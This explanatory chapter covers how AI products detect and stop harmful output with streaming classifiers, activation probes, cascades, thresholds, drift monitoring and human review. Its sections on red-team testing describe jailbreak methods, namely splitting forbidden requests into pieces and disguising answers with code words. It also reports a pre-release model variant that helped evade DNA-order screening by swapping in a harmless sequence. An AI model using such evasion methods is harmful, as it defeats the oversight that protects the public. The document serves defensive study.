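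### At the end, in chunks or at every token

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to write.

| When the product checks | First words appear after | What the user sees of a harmful answer that the check catches |
|---|---|---|
| When the answer is finished | 12 seconds, plus the check | Nothing |
| Every 100 tokens, holding each chunk until it passes | 2 seconds, plus the check | Any earlier chunks that looked harmless |
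| At every token, with no delay | A fraction of a second | Everything before the flag |

A classifier that reads the finished answer has the most context, but users wait longer for longer answers, so this approach suits a two-line reply better than an essay.

When an answer is checked in chunks, the wait for the first chunk doesn't depend on the answer's length. The classifier should read the earlier chunks along with the new one, since a harmful instruction can begin in one chunk and end in the next. If it rereads everything after each 100-token chunk, it processes 100 + 200 + … + 600 = 2,100 tokens to check a 600-token answer. If it reread everything after each token, it would process about 180,000. Streaming classifiers avoid this rereading by storing (caching) their intermediate results and processing only the new text.

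A token-by-token check can also delay the display slightly. If the display stays 20 tokens behind the classifier, the user waits an extra 0.4 seconds and never sees the last 15 words or so before a flag.

### What the user sees when a check steps in

The simplest response to a flag is to stop writing. That leaves the user with half an answer, so the product needs to add a short explanation, or people will assume the app has crashed.

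A product can also withdraw the answer by replacing the text on the screen with a notice, though the user may already have read or copied the answer. The product should also delete the answer from the conversation history sent to the model, because otherwise the user could ask the model to continue it. Developers who receive the stream through an API have to handle the withdrawal themselves.

Pausing an answer does less damage than ending it when the flag is a mistake. For higher-risk subjects, OpenAI's design for GPT-6 Astra pauses the stream at the first sign of possible harm while a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the harm, the product blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise, the answer resumes, and the user notices at most a brief pause.

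Speech can't be deleted once the user has heard it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes live checks on both sides of a voice conversation. When these checks detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

A late check is most serious when the model can take actions, because a product can withdraw text but usually can't reverse a payment. OpenAI runs its monitor for unauthorised actions while Astra works, and warns that a harmful action can happen before the monitor pauses the task.

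The code that stops a flagged answer also has to work. When outside testers attacked an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, one tester seemed to have beaten it. Anthropic then found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a bug had let people receive up to 128 tokens, or nearly 100 words, after the flag.

### Pictures and video

The product can generate a whole picture, check it and display it only if it passes, because an unfinished picture is of little use and users expect to wait for a finished one. The company pays to generate every picture it discards, which is one reason to check the prompt first.

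A check on the finished image can still miss forbidden pictures, as it did in OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for a newer version, Images 2.6. A generator that shows a rough preview and gradually sharpens it also loses part of the advantage of checking the whole picture, unless it checks the preview too.

Video takes more work to check because a ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures. Checking one frame a second takes only ten checks but could miss something that appears for half a second. The harm may also lie in the movement, or in the combination of picture and sound, as when someone adds a faked voice to an innocent clip of a politician. A product can check all of this before it shows a recorded clip, but live video, like streamed text, has to be shown before the whole of it can be checked.

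### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, explains in detail how to build a token-by-token check for text. The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that an untrained person would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions to build such a weapon. A jailbreak that works once is therefore much less dangerous than one that works nearly every time.

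The developers started from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry but block help with acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Listing what is allowed is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests, because it shows the classifier what counts as ordinary chemistry.

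Language models then turned the rules into training examples:

1. A model that Anthropic had trained to help but not to refuse wrote questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known kinds of jailbreak.
4. A model invented further attacks, including some that ran over several messages.

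The team added a pool of harmless text from contractors. Because the examples are generated from the rules, Anthropic can change a rule and generate new ones without waiting for real violations.

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. At each token, the answer classifier estimates whether the full answer will turn out to be harmful. Training reduces this quantity:

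loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens of (error in predicting the label)

The first part maintains the classifier's ability to process ordinary language, and λ sets the weight of this part. The second part trains the classifier to predict the correct label as early as it can.

The researchers got better results when they used the highest score so far, rather than the latest one, as the prediction at each token. This matches how the product works, because the product can't undo a decision to stop an answer. But the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training harder. As a compromise, training can start with each token's own score and gradually shift to the highest score so far.

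Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. No tester got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

A later version was practical enough to use. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers evaluated this version with automated tests. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, which was stricter and refused too often, so they don't show how well the later one resists human attackers.

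### Why reading the answer alone failed

Further testing found two kinds of attack that got through. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text and has the model put them back together. The prompt classifier misses the request because it never appears in one piece. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance by replacing revealing words with agreed substitutes. Someone who reads only the answer may be unable to tell what it means.

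These attacks also make the model less capable, because it has to do the disguising as well as the chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of them right, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker would therefore get many wrong answers. However, the gap between the two attacks is worrying, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

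Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the question and the answer together. It first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks the new tokens in small batches in the context of the whole conversation. A coded answer is easier to understand alongside the message that set up the code. A request split into pieces also tends to become visible once the model starts to reassemble it.

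The new classifier needed no special training. Anthropic used its existing type of prompt classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, to check answers as well as prompts. This model is larger than the old answer classifier, so the safeguards needed about 50% more computing power.

Testers then tried to get both systems to answer eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least six answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give. The testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers. Four of them worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the testers' estimates. In 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, the testers found two, one of which worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours.

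### What a cascade saves

Anthropic brought the cost down with a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first costs about a third as much to run as the second, which is built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and reads only the 10% or so of traffic that the first one flags. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is:

- first stage: 100% × ⅓ = 0.333
- second stage: 10% × 1 = 0.100
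- total: 0.433

The first stage therefore accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or about 77% of the total, although each of its checks adds little. Halving the share of traffic that goes to the second stage would save only 12%, so any large saving has to come from the first stage, which checks all traffic.

The cascade also accounts for only part of the 5.4-fold reduction in compute relative to the single exchange classifier. Running the updated Haiku 4.5 classifier alone on all traffic would already have cut compute by a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The round numbers above imply a factor of 2.3, so they presumably leave out some of the compute the real system uses.

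### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, from which it works out what to write next. An outside classifier ignores these and builds up its own understanding of the text from nothing. A linear probe makes use of them. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

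*z*ₜ = *W* · *a*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The score *z*ₜ can be any number, and *p*ₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, which is 50% when *z*ₜ is 0.

The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on all the layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

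A basic probe is jumpy. One odd word can produce a very high score, and in a streaming product a single flag ends the answer. Anthropic therefore averages the scores over 16 tokens in training:

*s*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3, which gives a probability of about 5%. The high-scoring token alone would give almost 100%. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 give 88%, so consistent moderate scores still produce a high probability. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through. In operation, Anthropic uses a running average that gives the newest tokens more influence, because the software then has to store only one number between tokens.

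The second change is to the probe's training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, after which one stays harmless and the other moves on to weapons. If every token counts equally in training, the same lesson is labelled "harmless" in one example and "harmful" in the other. The probe can then do no better than give the lesson a 50% probability of being harmful, even in conversations that stay harmless.

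Anthropic instead weights the error at each token by how harmful the probe currently judges that point to be:

loss = sum over tokens of *w*ₜ × (error in predicting the label from *s*ₜ)

*w*ₜ = e^(*s*ₜ/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(*s*/τ) over all tokens)

The constant τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Anthropic set it at 1, which gives a token with an average score of −4 about 1/1,100 of the weight of a token with a score of 3. In the conversation that turns to weapons, the probe can score the opening lesson as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it gives high scores later. In the harmless conversation, any confident false alarm gets most of the weight and a heavy penalty. This suits a product that streams its answers, because one false alarm is enough to spoil an answer.

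The researchers tried the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack testing. With every classifier set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, the probe stopped more attacks than the light first-stage classifier and nearly as many as the one built on Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. Probes that read only some of the layers did worse. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the outside classifiers, which is a drawback for students and researchers. Because the attacks were recorded earlier, nobody could adapt them to the probe.

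Although the probe is simple, combining it with the Haiku 4.5 classifier worked better than combining two outside classifiers. The probe and the outside classifier tend to make different mistakes, while two outside classifiers often miss the same attacks. However, a company has to train a new probe for each model, and only someone with access to the model's activations can run one. A developer who rents a model through an API therefore has to rely on the model's owner to run the probe.

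### Four systems compared

Anthropic's production system runs the probe first. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A low classifier score can therefore offset a high probe score. For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75.

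*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares all four systems. Costs are relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
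| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores real traffic without controlling what users see. It ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 on exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05%, so about 500 in a million would have ended in a refusal. These include any real attempts to get weapons information, so the share of harmless exchanges that would have been blocked is somewhat lower.

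The system also needs little compute, because the probe uses almost none and the second classifier runs on only 5.5% of traffic. By the earlier measure, that is about 0.055 units, or an eighth of the cascade's 0.433. If the older pair of classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the production system would add less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but Anthropic's later version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests. The two-stage cascade refused fewer requests than the production system that replaced it.

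Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got half-detailed answers to all eight questions. That is a good result, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the production system had been as weak as the oldest one, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The test conditions also differed between systems, which guarded different Claude models. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave the testers sample questions to practise on.

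A bounty programme also attracts only some of the people who might attack a product. No tester in the programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. The table doesn't count those attacks, which would change the cascade's place in it.

All of these tests were about weapons of mass destruction. The same method could produce a classifier for self-harm or harassment with a different constitution, but the results might not carry over. The measure of success might also need to change. It makes sense to ignore an attack that gets two answers out of eight when building a weapon takes dozens of steps, but a single harmful answer to a suicidal teenager is already a failure.

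### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

In the design described in its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also puts a fast check before a slow one, but the fast check is a topic filter. It detects whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, the two areas where OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards. Some of the topic classifiers read the text, and others read the model's activations. If any of them flags the content, a reasoning monitor similar to gpt-oss-safeguard identifies the kind of threat the reply poses, if any, and blocks high-risk replies.

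Anthropic's first stage is designed to detect attacks, so an ordinary question about viruses should usually not go on to the next stage. OpenAI's first stage would send that question on because it is about biology. Filtering by topic takes more computing when many users ask innocent questions about the subject, but it is easier than detecting attacks because the filter doesn't have to judge intent. To get past it, an attacker has to hide what the conversation is about. Activation classifiers make that harder because the model has to represent the subject internally to answer.

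The second tier blocks some content that the model's training would allow, such as help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Scientists who need that help can apply through their organisation for an access programme with looser limits. OpenAI gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk in cybersecurity, because a user can split an attack into steps that each look permissible.

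For GPT-5.6, which used the same two tiers, OpenAI published how much of a set of difficult cases the system caught:

| Area | Recall on prompts | Recall on answers | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure is higher than the other two, presumably because it counts a case as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. Checking both is clearly worthwhile in biology, but in cybersecurity, checking the prompt adds less than one percentage point to what the answer check catches. If the two cybersecurity checks missed cases independently, together they would have caught about 95%, but they evidently miss many of the same ones, perhaps because attack code and defensive code look alike.

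The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, often within hours. The testers had help that a real attacker wouldn't have, including the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI worked to block each attack the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them.

Astra did better in later tests. Four private companies attacked it before release, again with extra access, and found no jailbreak that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%, according to OpenAI.

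A newer model can be easier to jailbreak than the one before. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, reports that OpenAI changed where its two new models refuse high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks fall. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening when the outside classifiers were off, but every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test.

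## How often are the checks wrong, and what do mistakes cost?

A check can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of what it flags, because very few messages break the rules. Suppose a product receives 100 million messages a day, of which 10,000 violate its policy, and its input check catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. Each day it would correctly flag 9,000 messages and wrongly flag about 100,000, so about 92% of the flagged messages would be harmless under the policy.

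- Violations flagged: 90% of 10,000 = 9,000
- Harmless messages flagged: 0.1% of 99,990,000 ≈ 100,000
- Precision: 9,000 ÷ 109,000 ≈ 8%

About eleven of every twelve flags are mistakes. Catching more violations would hardly change that, since even if the check caught all 10,000, only 9% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009%, or one harmless message in 11,000.

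The errors also add up for each user. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day sends 7,300 a year and can expect about seven false flags. If every flag led to a suspension, nearly all regular users would be suspended within a year.

### Adding a second check

Suppose a second check, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, examines only the messages the first one flags. It would still flag 8,550 of the 9,000 violations but only about 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless messages, raising precision to about 90%. The regular user's chance of a false flag would fall to about 7% a year, but the product would miss 1,450 violations a day instead of 1,000.

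The calculation assumes that the two checks err independently, and they often don't. The first classifier wrongly flagged the 100,000 harmless messages, which include murder scenes from novels and nurses' questions about overdoses. A second classifier trained on similar examples will probably flag many of them too. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, 20,000 would remain and precision would be 30%. A team should therefore test the second check on messages that the first one flagged, because an ordinary test set will overstate its accuracy.

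When the checks in a cascade are similar, the violations that reach the second check tend to be obvious ones, so it may catch more than 95% of them. Similarity doesn't have this advantage when a product acts on a flag from either check, as with GPT-5.6's overlapping checks on cybersecurity prompts and answers. Pairing different kinds of checks, as Anthropic does with its probe and outside classifier, reduces the overlap.

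### A child-abuse classifier in tests and in use

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document on how a model was built and how well it works, for a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images of child sexual abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes it as the first model card for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free moderation software and worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to it, so it has an interest in the classifier's success. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

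The card reports both an offline evaluation, on labelled images held back from training, and an online one, on real traffic. Precision can differ greatly between the two just because the mix of images is different. A check with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate has a precision of 99.9% on a test set in which half the items are violations, but only 8% on traffic where one item in 10,000 is a violation. The types of harmless images also matter, since a test set may contain fewer beach photos and medical pictures than people actually upload.

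Recall is easy to measure offline, because every image has a label. On live traffic, nobody knows how many violations the classifier missed. In the example of 100 million messages, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages to find one.

OpenAI's live evaluation therefore compares the new classifier with its existing tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. Reviewers would also look at about 480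 fewer innocent images. The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools miss.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure:

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a strict threshold |
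| invideo AI, a video-making service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Precision combined with the company's own rules on bans |
| SafetyKit, which sells moderation software | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall on one kind of material |

The card also breaks recall down by the apparent age, race and sex of the child. The main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images of children tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it was 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an image of a Black child. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this holds for real cases only if the test set resembles them, and that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Performance was also weaker on images of the youngest children. ROOST notes that OpenAI hasn't yet tested the classifier on video.

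A lower threshold would catch more images in every group but produce more false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each race would require software to classify every child in every upload by race, which would introduce more errors. Better training data is probably more practical, but OpenAI depends on other organisations for it.

### What each layer adds

Developers can test a product's safeguards together or switch some off to see what changes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of this kind for GPT-4o's image generator. The "filters" block prompts and finished pictures, while the "refusals" come from the chat model, which can decline to start the generator. A score of 1 is perfect on both measures.

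| Test prompts | Safety: filters only | Safety: filters and refusals | Avoiding over-refusal: filters only | Avoiding over-refusal: filters and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Generated automatically | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Modelled on real use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the automatically generated prompts, adding refusals cut unsafe results from 31 to 25 per thousand but raised wrongful refusals from 101 to 170 per thousand. On the outside testers' prompts, it cut unsafe results by about a third but more than doubled wrongful refusals. On prompts modelled on real use, it had very little effect.

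Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. On the outside testers' 364 prompts for erotic content, safety rose from 0.971 to 0.979, a difference of about three pictures. OpenAI has since changed its image safeguards. ChatGPT Images 2.5 has new safeguards as well as ones based on those in Images 2.0, so the 2025 figures are better evidence about the trade-off than about the current product.

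In this test, the refusals added little to filters that were already working, but they could matter a great deal if those filters failed.

In SecureBio's test, with the outside classifiers off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but its advice could still have worked for a dangerous sequence.

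The full production safeguards blocked every request, so testing only the complete product would have produced a perfect score and hidden the fault in the model. SecureBio reported preliminary findings four days after getting access, in time for OpenAI to correct the model before release. The model's own refusals matter because a jailbreak might defeat the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn the classifiers off for approved researchers.

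### Languages, dialects and professions

A check's error rate can be much higher for some users than it is on average. In Meta's tests, for example, Llama Guard 4 missed far more violations in other languages than in English, though it also raised fewer false alarms in those languages. This may be because the classifier gives lower scores in those languages, which makes a single threshold stricter for English. Lowering the threshold for the other languages might catch some of the missed violations but also raise more false alarms.

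OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new moderation model is more accurate than the previous one, especially in languages other than English. OpenAI's later information sheet for developers mentions better accuracy across forty languages but gives no figure for any of them, so a developer launching in Swahili or Bengali would have to test the model's accuracy in that language.

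With dialects, the problem may instead be false alarms. If the people who label training examples mistake a friendly insult for a hostile one, the classifier learns to make the same mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues note that researchers have documented demographic disparities in text moderation for years. Correcting a bias doesn't have to reduce accuracy. When OpenAI added 69,000 artificial sentences to counter one bias in an earlier moderation model, the model's average score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect.

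Professionals run into false alarms because of what they work on. If all 100,000 false alarms in the daily example fell on the 1% of messages about medicine, crime and computer security, the check would wrongly flag 10% of those messages. A nurse who asked 20 such questions in a shift would get two flags on average. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on turned away more harmless biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A biology student would notice that change, even though it would barely affect the average over all ChatGPT users.

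Some of these flags aren't really classifier errors. OpenAI's *Moderation* shows developers a sample result in which a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and is flagged. The label is correct, but an assistant for film students should probably accept the frame. Even a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as decisions to block.

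### Comparisons by outsiders

Independent comparisons are useful to a developer choosing between vendors' classifiers, but the ranking depends heavily on the test. In experiments by Majhi and colleagues, WildGuard did far better than a small version of Llama Guard 3, but the experiments used jailbreak prompts, which Meta didn't build Llama Guard to detect. A test of hate speech or self-harm could rank the two differently.

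Vendors' own tests have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that its small policy-reading models were more accurate than GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose reasoning model, at applying several policies at once. That is useful evidence for that task, but it doesn't show which model would do better with one simple rule.

Independent evidence is scarcest for child-abuse classifiers. Rodriguez and colleagues say that other developers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether competing tools treat Black children better. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers" because legal limits on handling the material make evaluation difficult, and whoever publishes first exposes their own weaknesses. In its card, OpenAI calls for a shared, independent benchmark, and ROOST has begun researching how accurate these tools are.

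### Setting a threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *M* be the cost of missing a violation, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *p* the probability that a message violates the policy. Flagging the message is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring it is higher:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the product should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being a violation.

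A classifier's score usually isn't the probability that a message violates the rules. For example, if a classifier was trained on equal numbers of violating and harmless messages, a score of 0.8 might mean odds of 4 to 1 that a message is violating in a similar mix. In traffic where one message in 10,000 violates the rules, the same score would mean odds of 4 to 9,999, or about one chance in 2,500. A developer who read it as an 80% probability would overestimate the chance of a violation by a factor of about 2,000.

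A team can avoid this problem by counting errors at several thresholds on labelled examples and scaling the results to its real traffic. The rates below are invented and apply to the same 100 million messages.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations missed per day | Harmless messages flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 0.01% | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
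| Low | 97% | 1% | 300 | 1,000,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops 1,500 more violations but creates 90,000 more false alarms, or 60 for each additional violation stopped. Lowering it from medium to low stops another 700 but creates 900,000 more false alarms, or nearly 1,300 for each additional violation stopped. The medium threshold is the best of the three if missing a violation is between 60 and about 1,300 times as bad as a false alarm.

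Nobody can calculate that ratio exactly, but it depends on what happens after a flag. A low threshold is fine for showing a helpline beside an answer. ChatGPT's new warning to people who look for child abuse material has much more serious consequences. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. A mistaken flag locks someone out for a day and implicitly accuses them of seeking child abuse material. The same classifier can trigger both kinds of response, with a different threshold for each.

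When GPT-4o's image generator launched, users could not edit uploaded photographs of children, so a classifier checked whether a realistic picture showed a child or an adult. OpenAI deliberately tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 photographs of children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as children, about 270, showed something else. Many were presumably of young-looking adults, who would have been unable to edit their own photographs. These mistakes are acceptable if the alternative is letting strangers alter pictures of real children.

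The 80% precision in this test also depends on the mix of pictures. Children appeared in more than a quarter of them. If children appeared in one upload in twenty and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 35%.

### When the traffic changes

A threshold that works now may stop working well when new slang appears, a product launches in another country, or attackers find a new method. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error message. The team may not find out until someone labels new examples days or weeks later.

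Without labels, software can still check for warning signs by comparing a classifier's recent scores with scores from a period when it was known to work. Leong used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 95% of the old scores but only 80% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the gap is at least 0.15. With 100 scores on each side, chance alone produces a gap of at least 0.19 about one time in twenty, so a gap of 0.15 would be weak evidence of a change. With 1,000 on each side, that threshold falls to 0.06. Collecting scores over a longer period makes smaller changes detectable but delays the warning.

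Leong tested this on four classifiers and five kinds of change, with windows of 100 or 200 scores. In 86.8% of the runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With the 100-score window, the alarm came an average of about 40 messages after the change. False alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic resembling a real product's, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative messages.

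These tests were easier than real use because the original streams were harmless and the changed ones consisted mostly of harmful prompts, so the scores moved a lot. If one message in 10,000 is a violation, a window of 100 usually contains none. Recall could halve without visibly changing the overall distribution of scores if attackers switched to a method that the classifier misses. A score monitor is therefore more likely to detect a new kind of user than a new kind of attack, so the team still needs people to label fresh samples.

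Adjusting the classifier automatically after an alarm is harder than raising the alarm. Leong tested a method that keeps every label the classifier can't rule out and flags a message as uncertain unless exactly one label remains. After an alarm, the method gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. This reweighting failed without warning for three of the four classifiers, because the software rated no old example as similar to the new messages. Simplifying the data helped with one of the five kinds of change, but Leong didn't test it on the others.

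Published accuracy figures also go out of date. OpenAI released its moderation model's scores by category in June 2026, but the scores come from tests it ran in September 2024 and don't cover newer datasets.

A reasoning model used as a check can also fail silently if the developer sets its output limit too low. The model may use all its tokens on hidden reasoning and return nothing, and the software may then record a default score as if the check had worked. With a limit of 16 tokens, the three reasoning models that Leong tested returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. OpenAI's o3 returned valid scores for half of the harmless prompts at a limit of about 46 tokens, but needed about 117 to do the same for harmful prompts with an attack string attached. Those prompts were also longer, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a limit that works in a quick trial with ordinary messages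 could fail on the messages the check is meant to catch, so the software should count an empty reply as a failed check.

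## How do people review what the machines flag?

The check in the earlier example flagged about 109,000 messages a day. If one person can decide 100 cases a day, reviewing them all would take nearly 1,100 people. Software therefore has to handle most flags, by blocking an answer or showing a helpline, while people review the cases where a mistake would be serious. Those cases go into a review queue, an ordered list from which each reviewer takes the next case.

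### Grouping and ordering the flags

One person may set off the same classifier ten times in an evening, so it makes sense to group flags by account before anyone reads them. Anthropic groups some of its flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags in one day, according to AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Anthropic post.

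Grouping also filters out chance errors. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, someone who has 20 harmless conversations a day has an 18% chance of at least one false flag on any given day, but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. This assumes the errors are independent, and they often aren't. A crime writer whose chapters all resemble murder plans could easily get three false flags in a day.

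Waiting for a pattern is dangerous when a single message announces a shooting, so flags of that kind need a route that skips the grouping. Software can rank the cases by multiplying the chance that a violation is real by its severity. The figures here are invented:

| Case | Chance that it is real | Severity, 0 to 100 | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat against a named school | 20% | 100 | 20 |
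| Script for a romance scam | 70% | 20 | 14 |
| Bulk spam | 95% | 5 | 4.75 |

The threat ranks first even though it is the most likely of the three to be a false alarm. The ranking should also account for how soon the harm could happen, because a warning about tonight is no help if a reviewer reads it tomorrow.

### When flags outnumber reviewers

Suppose ten reviewers each decide 100 cases a day and 1,200 cases arrive daily. The backlog grows by 200 cases a day and reaches 6,000 after 30 days. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a new case then waits six days. Hiring two more reviewers would stop the growth, but the backlog would remain at 6,000.

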